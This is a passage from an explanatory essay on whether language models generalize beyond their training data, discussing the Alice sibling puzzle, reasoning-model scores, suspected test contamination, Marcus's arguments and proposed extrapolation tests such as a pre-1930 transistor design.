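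Most of the conventional models were right less than 40% of the time. The best three, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, averaged between 48% and 59%, but their accuracy varied widely with the numbers used. GPT-4 was almost always wrong with one pair of numbers and almost always right with another. Yet the models did well on easier questions about the same family, including one with the same answer, how many girls there are in total. They could evidently read the numbers, add one and count Alice as a girl.

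Reasoning models did better. The table compares some of them on AIME 2024, a hard math competition for school students, and on a version of the Alice question about friends instead of siblings.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends question |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still varied widely when only the numbers changed. Accuracy varied little for o1-preview and o3-mini, which both averaged above 70% over three versions of the problem. The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models whose accuracy varied strongly, which doesn't match its results. The study appeared in January 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show how large the effect is in current ones. It also used only a few kinds of question, with four or six sets of numbers each.

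Marcus would count these results as further evidence of the limit he described, but they have a different cause. His network failed to copy odd numbers because of untrained input weights, whereas every word and number in this question is common, so all the input weights have been trained. The errors are closer to those of the place-value successor network, which was trained on every digit and still got three quarters of the new combinations wrong. They show that a language model can learn a relationship unreliably even when its training covered all the parts.

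Training on the question itself can hide this failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the Alice question became public, and it answered nearly all versions correctly, even with Bob in place of Alice. Its accuracy collapsed on a close variant that mentions both Alice and Bob and was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original question was in its training data. To test the effect, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. It went from almost 0% to high scores on both the original and the Bob version, but still did badly on the variant with both names. The similar results make it plausible that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained on the question, but they don't prove it.

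### What broad training changes

People who think Marcus's argument no longer matters often reply that a language model receives very few new inputs, because its training text is so large that a user's question nearly always resembles something in it or combines several things from it. The experiments on letter-shifting and zero lend this some support, since adding a few examples of what was missing helped a lot in both. On this view, the small-network results are correct but apply to a situation that seldom arises.

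If "resembles" is used so loosely that every recombination of existing text counts as familiar, then most human inventions were familiar too, and the claim that models fail on unfamiliar inputs becomes nearly impossible to test. Critics of language models tend to do the opposite, seeing a failure and concluding afterwards that the question must have been outside the training distribution. Neither side can learn much from an example unless it says beforehand which inputs are new.

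Another reply is that training on broad text teaches useful biases. Marcus's copying network was trained only on even numbers, whereas a language model is trained on huge numbers of repeated names, quotations and lists. Ye and colleagues build on work on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. An induction head works the same way for many different tokens, so it is much like the operation over variables that Marcus said a mind needs.

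This reply does not always hold, since the billion-weight models fail with zero. The biases a model learns can also cause errors. For example, Gemma-2 treats base 8 as base 10 with an occasional correction.

The prompt can also supply what training left out. To add an odd number or a missing symbol, an experimenter has to change a small network's training set, but the user of a language model can put an example or an explanation in the prompt. Ye and colleagues' results show that this can change which rule the model applies. Some users find that most of a model's silly mistakes disappear once they give it enough background. But the model must be able to carry out the rule it is given, and giving Claude the full method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help it at eight disks.

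One proposed test of extrapolation is to train a language model only on text from 1930 or earlier and ask it to design a transistor, which engineers first built in 1947. One skeptic has predicted that GPT-style models will never manage this, however large they become. The test is possible in principle because the necessary physics existed by 1930. Schrödinger published his equation in 1926, and someone proposed a field-effect transistor the same year.

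That proposal also makes the test hard to interpret. If the proposal is in the training text, a model that describes a transistor may be recalling it. If the developers remove it, they have to decide which related documents to remove too. Old books on the web often come with modern introductions and notes, which could reveal the answer. A failure would also be ambiguous, because far less text survives from before 1930 than current models train on, so the model might just be weak. The experiment on arithmetic without zero is a small version of the same idea, and its answer is easier to check.

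### Solving a problem that nobody had solved

Language models have solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Such a result is better evidence of generalization than a high score on a published test, because the model can't have memorized a solution that didn't exist. Mathematicians have to check that none did, since a forgotten paper sometimes turns out to contain one. A new solution rules out the crudest version of the skeptics' claim that a language model can only return what somebody has already written.

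The model may have produced these proofs without going outside its training distribution, because each step may be a standard one. Some mathematicians who have looked at the solutions say that they combine closely related known results. Combining known results is still generalization, but it differs from using an untrained symbol or continuing a curve far beyond the data.

Telling these apart requires knowing what the training data contained, how the model represented it, and which steps of the proof were new to the model. Companies seldom publish the data, and researchers only partly understand how models represent even a rule as simple as "+1". Skeptics and enthusiasts can therefore keep disagreeing about whether the training text contained something similar.

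Failures are no easier to classify. An outsider who saw only GPT-4's wrong answers about Alice's brother might think the question was unfamiliar to the model, although it answered the same question almost perfectly with different numbers. The fine-tuned Llama model is more informative on this point than the commercial ones because Nezhurina and colleagues wrote the Alice examples they added to its training and knew that the variant with both names was not among them.
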